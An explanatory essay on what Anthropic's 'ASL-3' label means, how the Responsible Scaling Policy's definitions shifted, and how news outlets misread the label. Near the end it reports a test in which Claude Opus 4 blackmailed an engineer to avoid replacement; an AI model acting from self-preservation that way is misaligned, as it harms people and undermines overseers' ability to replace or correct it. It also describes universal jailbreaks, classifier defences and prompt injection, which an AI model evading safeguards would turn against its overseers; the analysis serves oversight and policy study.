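# What "ASL-3 model" means, and how AI Safety Level labels are misread

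## What an AI Safety Level is

"Claude Opus 4 is an ASL-3 model" means that Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, applies a particular set of protections to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, and the level-three protections are divided into two standards. The ASL-3 Deployment Standard consists of measures against catastrophic misuse by people who have access to the model. The ASL-3 Security Standard consists of measures against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers that constitute it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines without Anthropic's protections against misuse. The label therefore describes what Anthropic does with the model, and only indirectly what the model can do. "ASL-3 model" is shorthand, which Anthropic also uses. The technical report that accompanied the launch, Anthropic's *Activating AI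 Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), mostly describes a model deployed "under" the ASL-3 Standard, but it also contains the phrase "ASL-3 models".

The labels come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk that the company first published in September 2023. Anthropic commits not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it has measures that keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic writes the policy, tests its own models against it and judges whether its protections are sufficient. The chief executive and a designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the decisions and share them with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. About once a year, an outside reviewer is to check whether Anthropic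 followed its procedures, but not whether it reached the right result. The policy does not cover misinformation, incitement to violence or fraud, which fall under a separate Usage Policy.

The label's meaning for Claude Opus 4 comes from version 2.2 of the RSP, which took effect on May 14, 2025, eight days before the model's launch. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of the policy up to May 2026, and the meaning of "AI Safety Level" has changed across them. Until October 2024 the term also referred to classes of models, and in February 2026 the company rewrote the whole policy.

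### From a threshold to a standard

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines an ASL Standard as "a set of technical and operational measures for safely training and deploying" the most advanced AI models. Which Standard a model needs depends on Capability Thresholds, levels of ability that Anthropic sets in advance. When a model reaches a threshold, its protections must be upgraded to a higher Standard, because keeping the existing ones would meaningfully raise the risk. Each threshold has Required Safeguards, the Standard or Standards that a model at that threshold must meet. A threshold can require a higher Standard for security without requiring one for deployment. For example, the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher requires the ASL-3 Security Standard but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

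The threshold that matters for Claude Opus 4 is CBRN-3, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain such weapons and deploy them. Anthropic judges whether the help is significant by comparing what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that these attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a list of abilities that would prompt stronger protections, but treats the list as sensitive, so the public cannot check a model against it.

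CBRN-3 requires both ASL-3 Standards. Anthropic reasons that a model with this ability could greatly increase how many people could do this kind of damage, with no clear prospect that defences would improve to match.

When a new model is notably more capable than the last one Anthropic fully examined, the company maps the most likely routes to harm and tests the model on the skills they require. It tests versions without safety training because refusals could hide an ability. It also informally forecasts how much results might improve before the next round of tests. If the tests and forecast show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold, Anthropic has ruled the threshold out and the model stays under ASL-2.

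If Anthropic cannot show that, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The policy's glossary describes the ASL-3 Standard as "required when a model cannot be certified as ASL-2 appropriate". This is why Claude Opus 4 could receive the ASL-3 protections even though Anthropic had not determined that it needed them. Before releasing a model under ASL-3, Anthropic must also write a report arguing that its measures meet the Standard and confirm by further assessment that the model does not need ASL-4.

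### What ASL-2 and ASL-3 contain

ASL-2 is the baseline, and it applied to every earlier Claude model that Anthropic deployed under these Standards. Its deployment measures are published documentation for each significant new model, enforcement of the Usage Policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests, automated misuse detection, filters on the data customers use to adapt a model, and channels for users to report dangerous outputs. For security, Anthropic asks for a system that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers, meaning people who exploit an easy opening when they find one. The measures are typical of a competently run technology company: supplier reviews, visitor logs, staff training, disk encryption, separation of internal systems, and restrictions on where copies of the weights may be kept.

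The ASL-3 Standards add to these measures and are intended to defend against more capable adversaries, specifically sophisticated non-state attackers.

For deployment, the test is whether Anthropic's measures are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". The policy breaks this into seven criteria:

- an account of who might misuse the model and how
- several layers of defence
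- adversarial testing of those defences
- quick repair of any breach
- continued monitoring
- rules for giving trusted users a less restricted version
- equivalent protection where a partner company hosts the model

None of the criteria has a numerical threshold. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that "robust" has more than one reasonable interpretation and adopts a qualitative one. This interpretation requires the company to identify the most likely paths to a CBRN weapon and put significant obstacles in them. Anthropic rejects stricter interpretations that would require protection against every path or protection that never fails, partly because the policy's provisions for monitoring and repair presuppose that some attacks will succeed.

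The obstacles are based on a description of the attacker that Anthropic developed with biosecurity specialists. Making such a weapon is slow and prone to failure, and a non-expert would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. To get them, the attacker would need a jailbreak, a prompting technique that circumvents a model's protections. Because the attacker needs so many answers, a jailbreak that works once would be of little use. A universal jailbreak would help, because it works reliably for most questions in a field and leaves the answers detailed and correct.

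Anthropic's main defence is a set of separate language models, called Constitutional Classifiers, which monitor the inputs and outputs of Claude Opus 4 in real time and block a narrow range of dangerous material. To build them, Anthropic sorted uses into prohibited, permissible but close to the danger, and plainly permissible, then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Slower, more accurate monitoring runs afterwards to find jailbreaks the classifiers missed. Anthropic also pays outside testers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation. It exempts some vetted organisations from the classifiers where their legitimate work requires it.

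There is some evidence that the classifiers hinder attackers. In a public challenge, participants tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four did so on all eight, and Anthropic estimates that each of the four needed at least 33 hours. These figures do not apply directly to Claude Opus 4, because its classifiers are smaller than those in the challenge and Anthropic set a lower target for how often they block legitimate requests. The challenge also tested a different subject, since the production classifiers covered biological weapons at launch.

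For security, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy lists these attackers as politically motivated hackers, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees without access to the systems that process the weights, and state-sponsored programmes whose attacks are broad and untargeted. To meet the Standard, the company introduced more than 100 controls, many of them common at other security-conscious firms. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must identify themselves with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Company devices run only approved software.

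Anthropic also uses a less common control, which limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. A large model's weights take up so much storage that a thief has to move a lot of data, so the limit slows a theft down and makes it easier to notice. Anthropic describes this control as preliminary and expects the limits to become tight enough only over time.

### What ASL-3 leaves out

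The label's meaning depends as much on what the ASL-3 protections exclude as on what they cover. The broadest exclusion is by subject: Anthropic states in its post announcing the measures that the ASL-3 deployment measures do not aim to address issues unrelated to CBRN weapons. Many people would count help with cyberattacks among the dangers of a capable model, but version 2.2 of the RSP lists it as an ability for further study, without a Capability Threshold or Required Safeguards. The ASL-2 measures, including the model's trained refusals, still apply to such requests. But a user who persuades Claude Opus 4 to help with a fraud has not defeated an ASL-3 protection, because the ASL-3 deployment measures do not cover fraud.

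Even within CBRN, the coverage was partial at first. Anthropic initially limited the classifiers to biological weapons because it judged that these account for the vast majority of the risk, according to a footnote in its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025). The measures also do not aim to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or to withhold single facts that are commonly available, such as Anthropic's example of the chemical formula for the nerve agent sarin. The classifiers may block a question like that, but only incidentally.

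These limits are reasonable if Anthropic is right about what attackers need, since a person who needs months of guidance gains little from one formula. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats that require only a little guidance, and against routes to a weapon other than those it concentrated on. It considers both less likely, but admits it is uncertain about this.

The ASL-3 Standard's security requirements do not cover most theft by nation states. They cover state-sponsored groups that sweep the internet with known techniques, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic, whether with a newly devised sequence of attacks or by recruiting an employee. The policy also excludes about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state. Anthropic argues that further testing should confirm that a model at this level would not meaningfully increase the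 harm these excluded attackers can already do. It does not claim that they are unlikely to try.

The remaining exclusion concerns Anthropic's own staff, and version 2.2 widened it in the week before the launch. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excludes all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic applies that term to anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, whatever their skill. Anthropic argues that the CBRN-3 danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to bring about than a theft, and that relatively few employees could carry out a theft anyway. It does not say how many. But one theft followed by publication of the weights would also put an unguarded model in the hands of a large number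 of people, which weakens the argument. The exclusion does not appear to cover an outside criminal who takes over an employee's account, since Anthropic lists stolen credentials among the attacks it planned for.

### Four other readings of the label

ASL-3 is a set of protections, but press reports, commentators and users often take it for something else. Some treat it as a danger rating, on which an ASL-3 model is a more dangerous product than an ASL-2 model. Others take it for a measured capability, as if tests had shown that the model can help a novice build a weapon. Readers may also take the number for a score out of four, with ASL-3 one step below the top. And because the name resembles laboratory biosafety levels, which are four sets of practices, equipment and facilities for work with biological agents, some readers think it is a containment class for something hazardous.

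## How Anthropic's definition of the term changed

Anthropic introduced the phrase "ASL-3 model", which at first meant a kind of model. In September 2023 the company sorted models into levels by what they could do, so people who take ASL-3 for a danger rating or a measured capability are close to Anthropic's original definition. Anthropic dropped that definition in October 2024 and narrowed the term again in February 2026. Its policy now uses ASL only for protections that existing models already have.

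### The definitions of 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined an ASL-3 model as one with at least one of two abilities. The first was the ability to substantially increase the risk of someone deliberately causing a catastrophe, compared with what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. A model could increase that risk by enabling more people to cause a catastrophe, lowering the cost or opening up new methods of attack. The second was autonomous replication, the ability to gather resources and keep itself running in the world without human help. Anthropic drew up a list of tasks to test for autonomous replication, and a model with an overall success rate of 50% counted as showing early signs of it. A model also met the definition if further work costing less than 1% of its training cost could bring out either ability.

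This definition does not mention protections, but Anthropic committed to having them for any model that met it. "Containment measures" had to be ready before Anthropic trained an ASL-3 model, and "deployment measures" before it released one. The containment measures addressed the dangers of merely possessing such a model, mainly theft, and were the forerunner of the Security Standard.

The lower levels also described models. ASL-2 meant models that do not yet pose a risk of catastrophe but show early signs of the abilities that could cause one. Such a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously pose no such risk, such as a 2018 language model or a chess program. Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2, and thought other companies' most advanced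 language models were probably ASL-2 too. That judgment makes sense only if the level describes a model, because Anthropic could estimate what its competitors' models could do but was not reporting on how those companies protected them.

Many readers would have met the term in the post announcing the policy, in which Anthropic (2023) described each level as a class of systems. ASL-3 "refers to systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse", or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The post also mentions "ASL-3 measures", but its explanation of ASL-3 describes dangerous models.

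The policy document has a fuller table, with a row for each level from ASL-1 to "ASL-5+" and columns for the level, its dangerous capabilities, the containment measures and the deployment measures. ASL-2 is marked "Our current safety level", and ASL-3 is marked "We are currently preparing these measures". The ASL-3 row therefore presents ASL-3 both as a kind of model that might arrive soon and as a set of measures that Anthropic was working on.

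In 2023, Anthropic intended "ASL-N" to "primarily refer to a specific set of safety measures", as a biosafety level specifies measures for a laboratory. It said this only in a footnote to the sentence that defines ASL-2 as a class of models. In the same footnote, it added that it was "colloquially useful" to call a model ASL-N if the model's capabilities merited the ASL-N measures. Under that usage, an "ASL-3 model" was one whose capabilities required ASL-3 measures but not yet ASL-4 measures.

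The footnote is hard to reconcile with the rest of the policy. Anthropic called the model sense colloquial, yet used it for the formal definitions. The list of initial commitments is also inconsistent, describing ASL-2 as the measures Anthropic takes with current models, but ASL-3 as a set of dangerous capabilities together with the measures they require. Someone who read the whole policy in 2023 could reasonably have understood the term in either sense, or in both.

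Even in the model sense, a model's level could change over time. Anthropic explained in another footnote that the levels depended on risk relative to a baseline, so a model that started at ASL-3 might later drop to ASL-2 because defences against biological or cyber attacks had improved or dangerous information had become easier to find. Anthropic excluded from the baseline any information that people could get from other companies' language models, since otherwise each developer could excuse its own model by pointing to everyone else's. In October 2024 it fixed the baseline for CBRN weapons at the online resources of 2023, so the later spread of dangerous information no longer lowered a model's assessed risk.

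### The redefinition of October 2024

Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect on October 15, 2024, removed the sense in which the term described a model. Anthropic introduced a definition of an ASL Standard as a set of measures. That definition was still in force when the company released Claude Opus 4. The glossary also defines "AI Safety Levels" as "technical and operational standards". Dangerous abilities, which had defined the levels in 2023, became Capability Thresholds, which trigger a Standard but are not part of it.

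Anthropic recorded the change in a changelog at the end of the document, under the heading "ASL definition changed". It wrote that the term "now refers to groups of technical and operational safeguards", whereas it had "previously also referred to models". The word "also" is fair, because the 2023 footnote had already put safeguards first. Anthropic explained that it could now target safeguards at specific capabilities, whereas it had previously worked with broad categories of model.

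Suppose a model could copy itself and gather resources, but could not help anyone build a weapon. Under the 2023 scheme it would have been an ASL-3 model, and all such models needed every ASL-3 measure, including strong defences against misuse by users, a danger this model did not pose. From version 2.0, the Required Safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches.

In the same update, Anthropic stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger for ASL-3. It replaced the old test with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic evaluates it further and speeds up work on stronger safeguards, but the model does not automatically need the ASL-3 Standard. Anthropic said it had originally chosen the replication threshold partly to have one in place while it learned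 more about the threats, and that it now believed the abilities it had first considered would not require ASL-3.

A model could therefore have been an ASL-3 model under the September 2023 definition and have needed only ASL-2 protections after October 2024, even though its capabilities had not changed. A model can also be ASL-3 only in the later sense, because the 2023 shorthand applied to models that had the relevant capabilities, not to models that Anthropic only could not rule out as having them. Claude Opus 4 was an ASL-3 model in the later sense at its release, but Anthropic had not shown that it was one in the earlier sense.

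The new definition also made the phrase "ASL-3 model" less precise in one respect. The 2023 scheme assigned each model a single level, but the new one lets a threshold require a higher Standard for security alone, so a model could have ASL-3 security and ASL-2 deployment measures. Calling such a model an "ASL-3 model" is at best incomplete, and an accurate description would have to name the two Standards separately.

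Some of the ASL-3 requirements also changed, although the number stayed the same. In 2023, Anthropic wanted ASL-3 security to make non-state attackers unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and to ensure that states could not steal them "without significant expense". In version 2.0, Anthropic summarised the same Standard as a high degree of protection against non-state attackers. It described this change as a clarification of which attackers were in scope, but the new summary describes less protection against states than the old one did. Anthropic also replaced many of the specific ASL-3 safeguards with general requirements, saying this would let it adapt the safeguards as its understanding improved. A 2023 statement about what ASL-3 guarantees is therefore an unreliable guide to a model released in 2025, even if the statement is about the protections rather than the model.

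Anthropic put the correction first in the changelog's list of the most notable changes and stated outright that the meaning was different. But the changelog starts on page 17 of an 18-page policy, and the executive summary at the front gives the new definition without mentioning that it replaced an old one. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic wrote at length under the same date about the ASL-3 safeguards it was planning and about cases in which it had fallen short of the previous version, but it did not mention the change of definition. The 2023 announcement was still online in August 2026, with no note that its definitions were out of date.

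A reader who uses the 2023 sense is therefore out of date rather than careless. Anthropic gave that definition in the post most likely to reach a general audience, and the post still presents it as current. Anthropic disclosed the change in its changelog and has reprinted the entry in later versions of the policy, but people seldom check a changelog for a term they think they understand.

The wording of version 2.0 may also have helped the older readings survive. Anthropic wrote in the introduction that the ASL Standards "correspond with a particular level of risk". According to the glossary, higher ASLs correspond to the stronger measures that more capable models require. Both statements are consistent with the new definition, because they relate the protections to risk or capability without equating them. But someone reading quickly could take either statement to mean that a higher number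 indicates a more dangerous model.

### Version 3.0 and later

The purpose of the levels changed next. Until 2026, Anthropic used ASL Standards to set out in advance what a more capable model would need. It had already loosened this scheme in March 2025, when it dropped its commitment to define evaluations for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. Its reason, reprinted in the changelog of version 3.0, was that Capability Thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model may be close to the threshold for one dangerous ability and far from the threshold for another.

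Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, rewrote the policy. According to a one-paragraph appendix, "Notes on ASLs", Anthropic still uses ASL to refer to and distinguish between "present levels of risk mitigations", meaning those it maintains for existing models. For future levels of capability, it has found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk from its systems, and which attackers or other actors that argument should address.

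The table of thresholds that now forms the core of the policy shows the difference. One threshold resembles the earlier CBRN-3 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. For this threshold, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections and briefly describes them, including classifiers at least as robust as the original Constitutional Classifiers. It says the details may change but the measures will remain at least as robust.

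Version 3.0 does not specify an ASL-4 for models that could help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses for these models. It also recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that such a model will not make attackers significantly more likely to succeed. Anthropic lists plans and recommended arguments, without an ASL number, for AI systems that have the opportunity to sabotage important work and for systems that could automate research.

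In version 2.2, "ASL-3" referred to requirements that a model's protections had to meet. In version 3.0, it mainly refers to the protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025, as a minimum that later protections should match. The document links the words "ASL-3 protections" to that month's announcement. The term still means a set of protections, as it has since October 2024, but readers can no longer look up the next level to find out what a more powerful model will need.

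Anthropic's explanation for dropping the lists only partly fits its earlier policy. Version 1.0 and the ASL-2 Standard in version 2.0 did contain many specific controls. For ASL-3, however, Anthropic had already announced in October 2024 that it was moving from specific safeguards to general requirements. The 2026 change therefore went beyond dropping lists of controls, because Anthropic also stopped attaching a numbered standard to each threshold before a model reached it.

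A standard set in advance may fit the model badly when it arrives, but outsiders can compare it with what the developer eventually does. Anthropic acknowledges that relying on arguments is difficult because people may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment of risk or a good response to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi went further, concluding that the policy rests on trust and is a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because it relies on flexibility and a "strong argument" and Anthropic can rewrite it at any time. He still expected "ASL-3 mitigations" to go on applying to Anthropic's models across the board. Those protections give outsiders the clearest standard for comparison in the new policy, because Anthropic had described them publicly before it promised to maintain them.

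Anthropic has not changed the definition since version 3.0. The paragraph on ASLs has the same wording in version 3.4, the ninth version of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. The four revisions after version 3.0 changed other parts of the policy, including the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's role in outside reviews, and the rules on who may see unredacted reports.

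### Exact and loose phrases since 2024

Since the redefinition, Anthropic has mostly used the term in its new sense, with some lapses. A phrase is exact if it makes clear that the number refers to a Standard or to protections, and loose if it attaches the number to the model without stating that connection.

| Date | Phrase | Where it appears | Exact or loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | "the ASL-3 Security Standard or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard" | Anthropic's policy web page | Exact |
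| October 2024 | "models stored under ASL-2 safeguards" | Anthropic's changelog for version 2.0 | Exact |
| March 2025 | "our current ASL-3 standards" | Anthropic's policy web page | Exact, but unclear about whether the standards were in use |
| March 2025 | "ASL-N models" | Changelog entry for version 2.1, reprinted by Anthropic | Loose |
| May 2025 | deployed "under" the ASL-3 Standard | Technical report on the launch of Claude Opus 4 | Exact |
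| May 2025 | "ASL-3 models" | The same technical report | Loose |
| February 2026 | "our ASL-3 protections" | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Exact |

Anthropic uses the phrase "ASL-N models" to describe a commitment it was abandoning, which dated from when models themselves had levels. "ASL-3 models" in the technical report is shorthand, and the rest of the report makes its meaning clear. Outsiders who use the same shorthand are mistaken only if they infer something about the model that the protections do not establish.

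When Anthropic wrote in March 2025 of safeguards "beyond our current ASL-3 standards", it meant the standards as they stood in its policy. The word "current" could easily suggest that Anthropic had already deployed a model under them, but it did not do so until May.

A model can also have some of the security associated with ASL-3 while it is still under ASL-2. In October 2024, when all its models were under ASL-2, Anthropic published a list of security controls it planned for ASL-3 and said that many were already in place. When a model moves to ASL-3, Anthropic commits to meeting the whole ASL-3 Standard, including the parts it had not finished.

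The numbered names of the Capability Thresholds also cause confusion. In a February 2026 notice, Anthropic said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the "AI R&D-4" threshold, which concerns the automation of AI research. The 4 is part of the threshold's name, and under version 2.2 the security requirement for that threshold was the ASL-3 Security Standard. A reader who took the notice to mean that Anthropic had tested the model for "ASL-4" would have confused a capability with a set of protections.

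Version 3.0 gave the thresholds descriptive names, which removes this confusion but also weakens the connection between a model's test results and an ASL label. Anthropic says in the policy that its first Risk Report, from February 2026, still uses ASL to distinguish between existing protections. Risk Reports describe the risks of Anthropic's models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, emphasizes particular dangers. Its contents list puts misalignment in high-stakes settings first in the analysis, meaning the danger that AI systems might act against their developers' intentions where the consequences could be severe. Its summary of recent policy changes has headings for thresholds, redactions and outside review, but none for ASLs.

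Anthropic now makes some judgments about thresholds without assigning an ASL number, including two about whether AI-assisted research had doubled the pace of progress. According to Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met this threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. A day later, in an amendment to its prospectus for investors, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had defined the threshold in version 3.4 partly by the observed or expected pace of AI progress. Crossing it calls for measures such as closer monitoring of internal AI development and outside review of the company's risk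 assessments.

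## Reading the label as a danger rating

On May 23, 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Axios presented ASL-3 as a measure of how dangerous the model was. Its article, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail*, reported that Anthropic had classified the model as Level 3 on a four-point scale, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk'", and had introduced extra safety measures as a result. Under the policy then in force, the level was the set of protections itself, rather than a verdict on the model that led to them.

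Axios did not name a source for the quoted words. They probably come from a graphic Anthropic published in 2023, when its AI Safety Levels still described models.

Most of the article is about the model's behaviour in tests, including an attempt to blackmail an engineer in a fictional company. Axios did separate this behaviour from the level, explaining that the ranking was "largely about" nuclear and biological weapons and that the model had also behaved in troubling ways. But the explanation comes after the headline, the opening and the statement about risk, so someone who stopped reading early would naturally connect the level with the blackmail. Further down, Axios reported that Anthropic's executives insisted the model was safe following the company's fixes, but it did not explain how a model could pose significantly higher risk and also be safe. Both can be true if the higher risk applies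 to the model without its protections and "safe" describes the model with them.

### How the wording hardened

Other outlets repeated the claim in stronger terms. The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's new AI bot can deceive, blackmail humans, deemed 'significantly higher risk'* credits Axios but moves the quotation into the headline, where the word "deemed" makes it sound like a formal finding. The article leaves out the explanation that the level mostly concerned weapons. It also says the ranking "came after testing revealed a series of concerning behaviors", a sequence Axios had not reported. The next paragraph describes the blackmail test, so the blackmail appears to have caused the ranking.

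The American Bazaar called Claude Opus 4 "a level three risk" that might drop to "risk level two" if further tests were reassuring, replacing the word "safety" in the level's name with "risk". The same article quotes a more careful statement that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made to Time. He said Anthropic was "not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". He explained that the company could not rule out that the model might help a novice terrorist, and so preferred to work under the ASL-3 standard.

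Someone who read "risk level two" as a danger rating would conclude that such a change had made the product less dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it might return Claude Opus 4 to the ASL-2 protections if it found that these were sufficient. Customers would then be using the same model with fewer protections. The new results would lower Anthropic's estimate of what the model could help people do, but removing protections would not make the model safer and might make it easier to misuse.

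Fortune was more accurate in an article that also covered the blackmail test. It described ASL-3 as a stricter standard requiring better protection against theft and misuse, and reported that Anthropic had not ruled out that Claude Opus 4 belonged under ASL-2. But the next paragraph described models in the third level as "powerful enough to pose significant risks". As Fortune had just reported, Anthropic had not established that about Claude Opus 4.

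### Inherent and residual risk

None of these outlets set out the reasoning that leads from the level to the danger. It seems to be this:

1. A model's AI Safety Level rises with the risk that the model poses.
2. Claude Opus 4 has a higher level than Anthropic's earlier models.
3. So Claude Opus 4, as released, is more dangerous than the earlier models.

Claude Opus 4 did have a higher level, but the argument that it was therefore more dangerous uses "risk" in two senses. A model's inherent risk is the risk it would pose without protections, and its residual risk is the risk that remains with them. The level rises at least roughly with inherent risk. The conclusion is about residual risk, because people use the released model with its protections on.

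Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives the reading some support. It links the company's standards to "a particular level of risk" and concentrates the strictest safeguards on "the models that pose the greater risk". However, Anthropic also intends the safeguards required at each threshold to reduce the risk to acceptable levels. A reader who concludes that the released model is more dangerous must therefore assume that the stronger protections do not make up for the greater inherent risk. That might be true of Claude Opus 4, but it does not follow from the level, and Axios did not argue for it.

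Suppose, using invented numbers, that model A would lead to one serious misuse per 10,000 users without protections, and that its protections stop half of these. Model B is more capable and would lead to five per 10,000 without protections, but its protections are stronger. Each model's remaining risk is its rate without protections multiplied by the share of misuses its protections fail to stop.

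| Invented case | Serious misuses per 10,000 users without protections | Share stopped | Serious misuses remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Model B, protections work well | 5 | 95% | 0.25 |
| Model B, protections work less well | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| Model B, protections work badly | 5 | 80% | 1 |

If B's protections stop 95% of misuses, its residual risk is half of A's, even though its inherent risk is five times as high. If they stop only 80%, B's residual risk is twice A's. B would have the higher level in both cases, so readers can't tell from the level alone which model is more dangerous. The number of users matters too. If B had four times as many users as A, it would lead to twice as many serious misuses in total, even with the best protections in the table.

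Inherent risk still matters after release because protections can fail or disappear. If a thief published B's weights, the figure for people using the stolen copy would go back to five per 10,000.

Nobody knows how many people would try to build a weapon with a particular model or what share of them the protections would stop. But some published measurements show that protections can change which of two models scores better on a safety test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes a test of prompt injection, an attack in which text hidden in a web page or pop-up tries to divert a model from its user's instructions. Without safeguards, Claude Opus 4 scored 71% for preventing these attacks, below the 74% of the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. With safeguards, Claude Opus 4 scored 89% and Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 88%. These differences are small, and the safeguards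 tested are not part of ASL-3.

Anthropic also measured the effect of the ASL-3 safeguards. It gave its models tens of thousands of simple requests that clearly broke its Usage Policy, on subjects from weapons to hate speech. Without the safeguards, Claude Opus 4 responded harmfully to 1.57% of them, compared with 1.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic attributed the difference partly to Claude Opus 4's greater ability in biology. When it reran the biology requests with the safeguards on, they blocked every harmful response, and the overall rate fell to 1.24%, which Anthropic considers well within the margin of error of Claude Sonnet 3.7's rate.

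These were single, simple requests, so the result is weak evidence about an attacker who keeps trying for months. The result also shows how narrow the ASL-3 measures are, since most of the harmful responses remained because they concerned subjects those measures don't cover.

The level is therefore some evidence of inherent risk, though only for CBRN weapons. A reader who learned in 2025 that a model was under ASL-3 could infer that Anthropic thought it might give serious help to someone making such a weapon. This is weaker evidence than a finding that the model could give that help, because ASL-3 also covers models Anthropic is unsure about. Two models with the same inherent risk could have different levels if Anthropic was confident that one could not give serious help but was unsure about the other.

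*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the relationship between ASLs and risk more accurately than the news reports did. It describes ASLs as the measures required to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, so a higher number does not mean that the remaining risk is higher.

### Why the blackmail findings did not affect the level

In the blackmail test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails stated that its replacement was more capable and shared its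 values. Earlier models also blackmailed the engineer in a noticeable share of runs, though less often.

Anthropic built the scenario to produce extreme behaviour. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by acceptable means, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, so the company left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement.

The results appear in the system card's alignment assessment, which looks for hidden goals, deception and similar problems. Anthropic described it as a first-time pilot. The evaluations required by the Responsible Scaling Policy are in a separate part of the document and cover CBRN weapons, autonomy and hacking. Anthropic said it applied ASL-3 because, after these evaluations, it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the CBRN threshold.

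The policy had no Capability Threshold for deception, blackmail or attempts to avoid replacement. Anthropic cited AI systems that try to subvert their operators' goals as an example of a future risk that might lead it to refine the policy. The policy also required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned goals in any model that could fully automate a junior researcher's job. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4 had not reached that threshold.

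Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 because of evaluations of its skill with biological weapons, and would have had the same reason to do so if the model had never blackmailed anyone in the tests. Those evaluations would have left a model with little such skill under ASL-2, even if it had resorted to blackmail in every run. The earlier models that also resorted to blackmail were all under ASL-2.

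The Post Millennial's order of events is also misleading because Anthropic had already decided, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, to apply stronger protections to its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that the model needed them. The tests of Claude Opus 4 then gave it a reason under the policy to go ahead.

The system card's abstract lists the tests in the document, including the alignment assessment, and then says that Anthropic chose ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 "informed by the testing described here". A journalist who read only the abstract could reasonably think that the blackmail counted toward that decision. The full explanation of the decision comes several pages later.

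The gap in the policy was visible before the launch. The online commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* pointed out that the October 2024 revision contained nothing about scheming or about a model copying itself out of the company's control, apart from a brief reference to autonomous replication. The 2023 "containment" measures were supposed to cover a model's escape as well as theft by people, though according to the commentary this did not really apply at ASL-3 even then.

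Anthropic assessed the danger of misaligned behaviour separately from the level. In the system card, it judged that Claude Opus 4 was about as likely as earlier models to act against its developers' intentions. It added that the model was more capable and that people were likely to give it more powerful tools, which implied "some potential increase in risk". Later that year, Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by the same model, which it described as "not currently load-bearing" under its policy, meaning that no decision required by the policy depended on the report. A reader worried about the blackmail could find relevant evidence in both documents, but not in the ASL-3 label.

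### Withheld and delayed models in 2026

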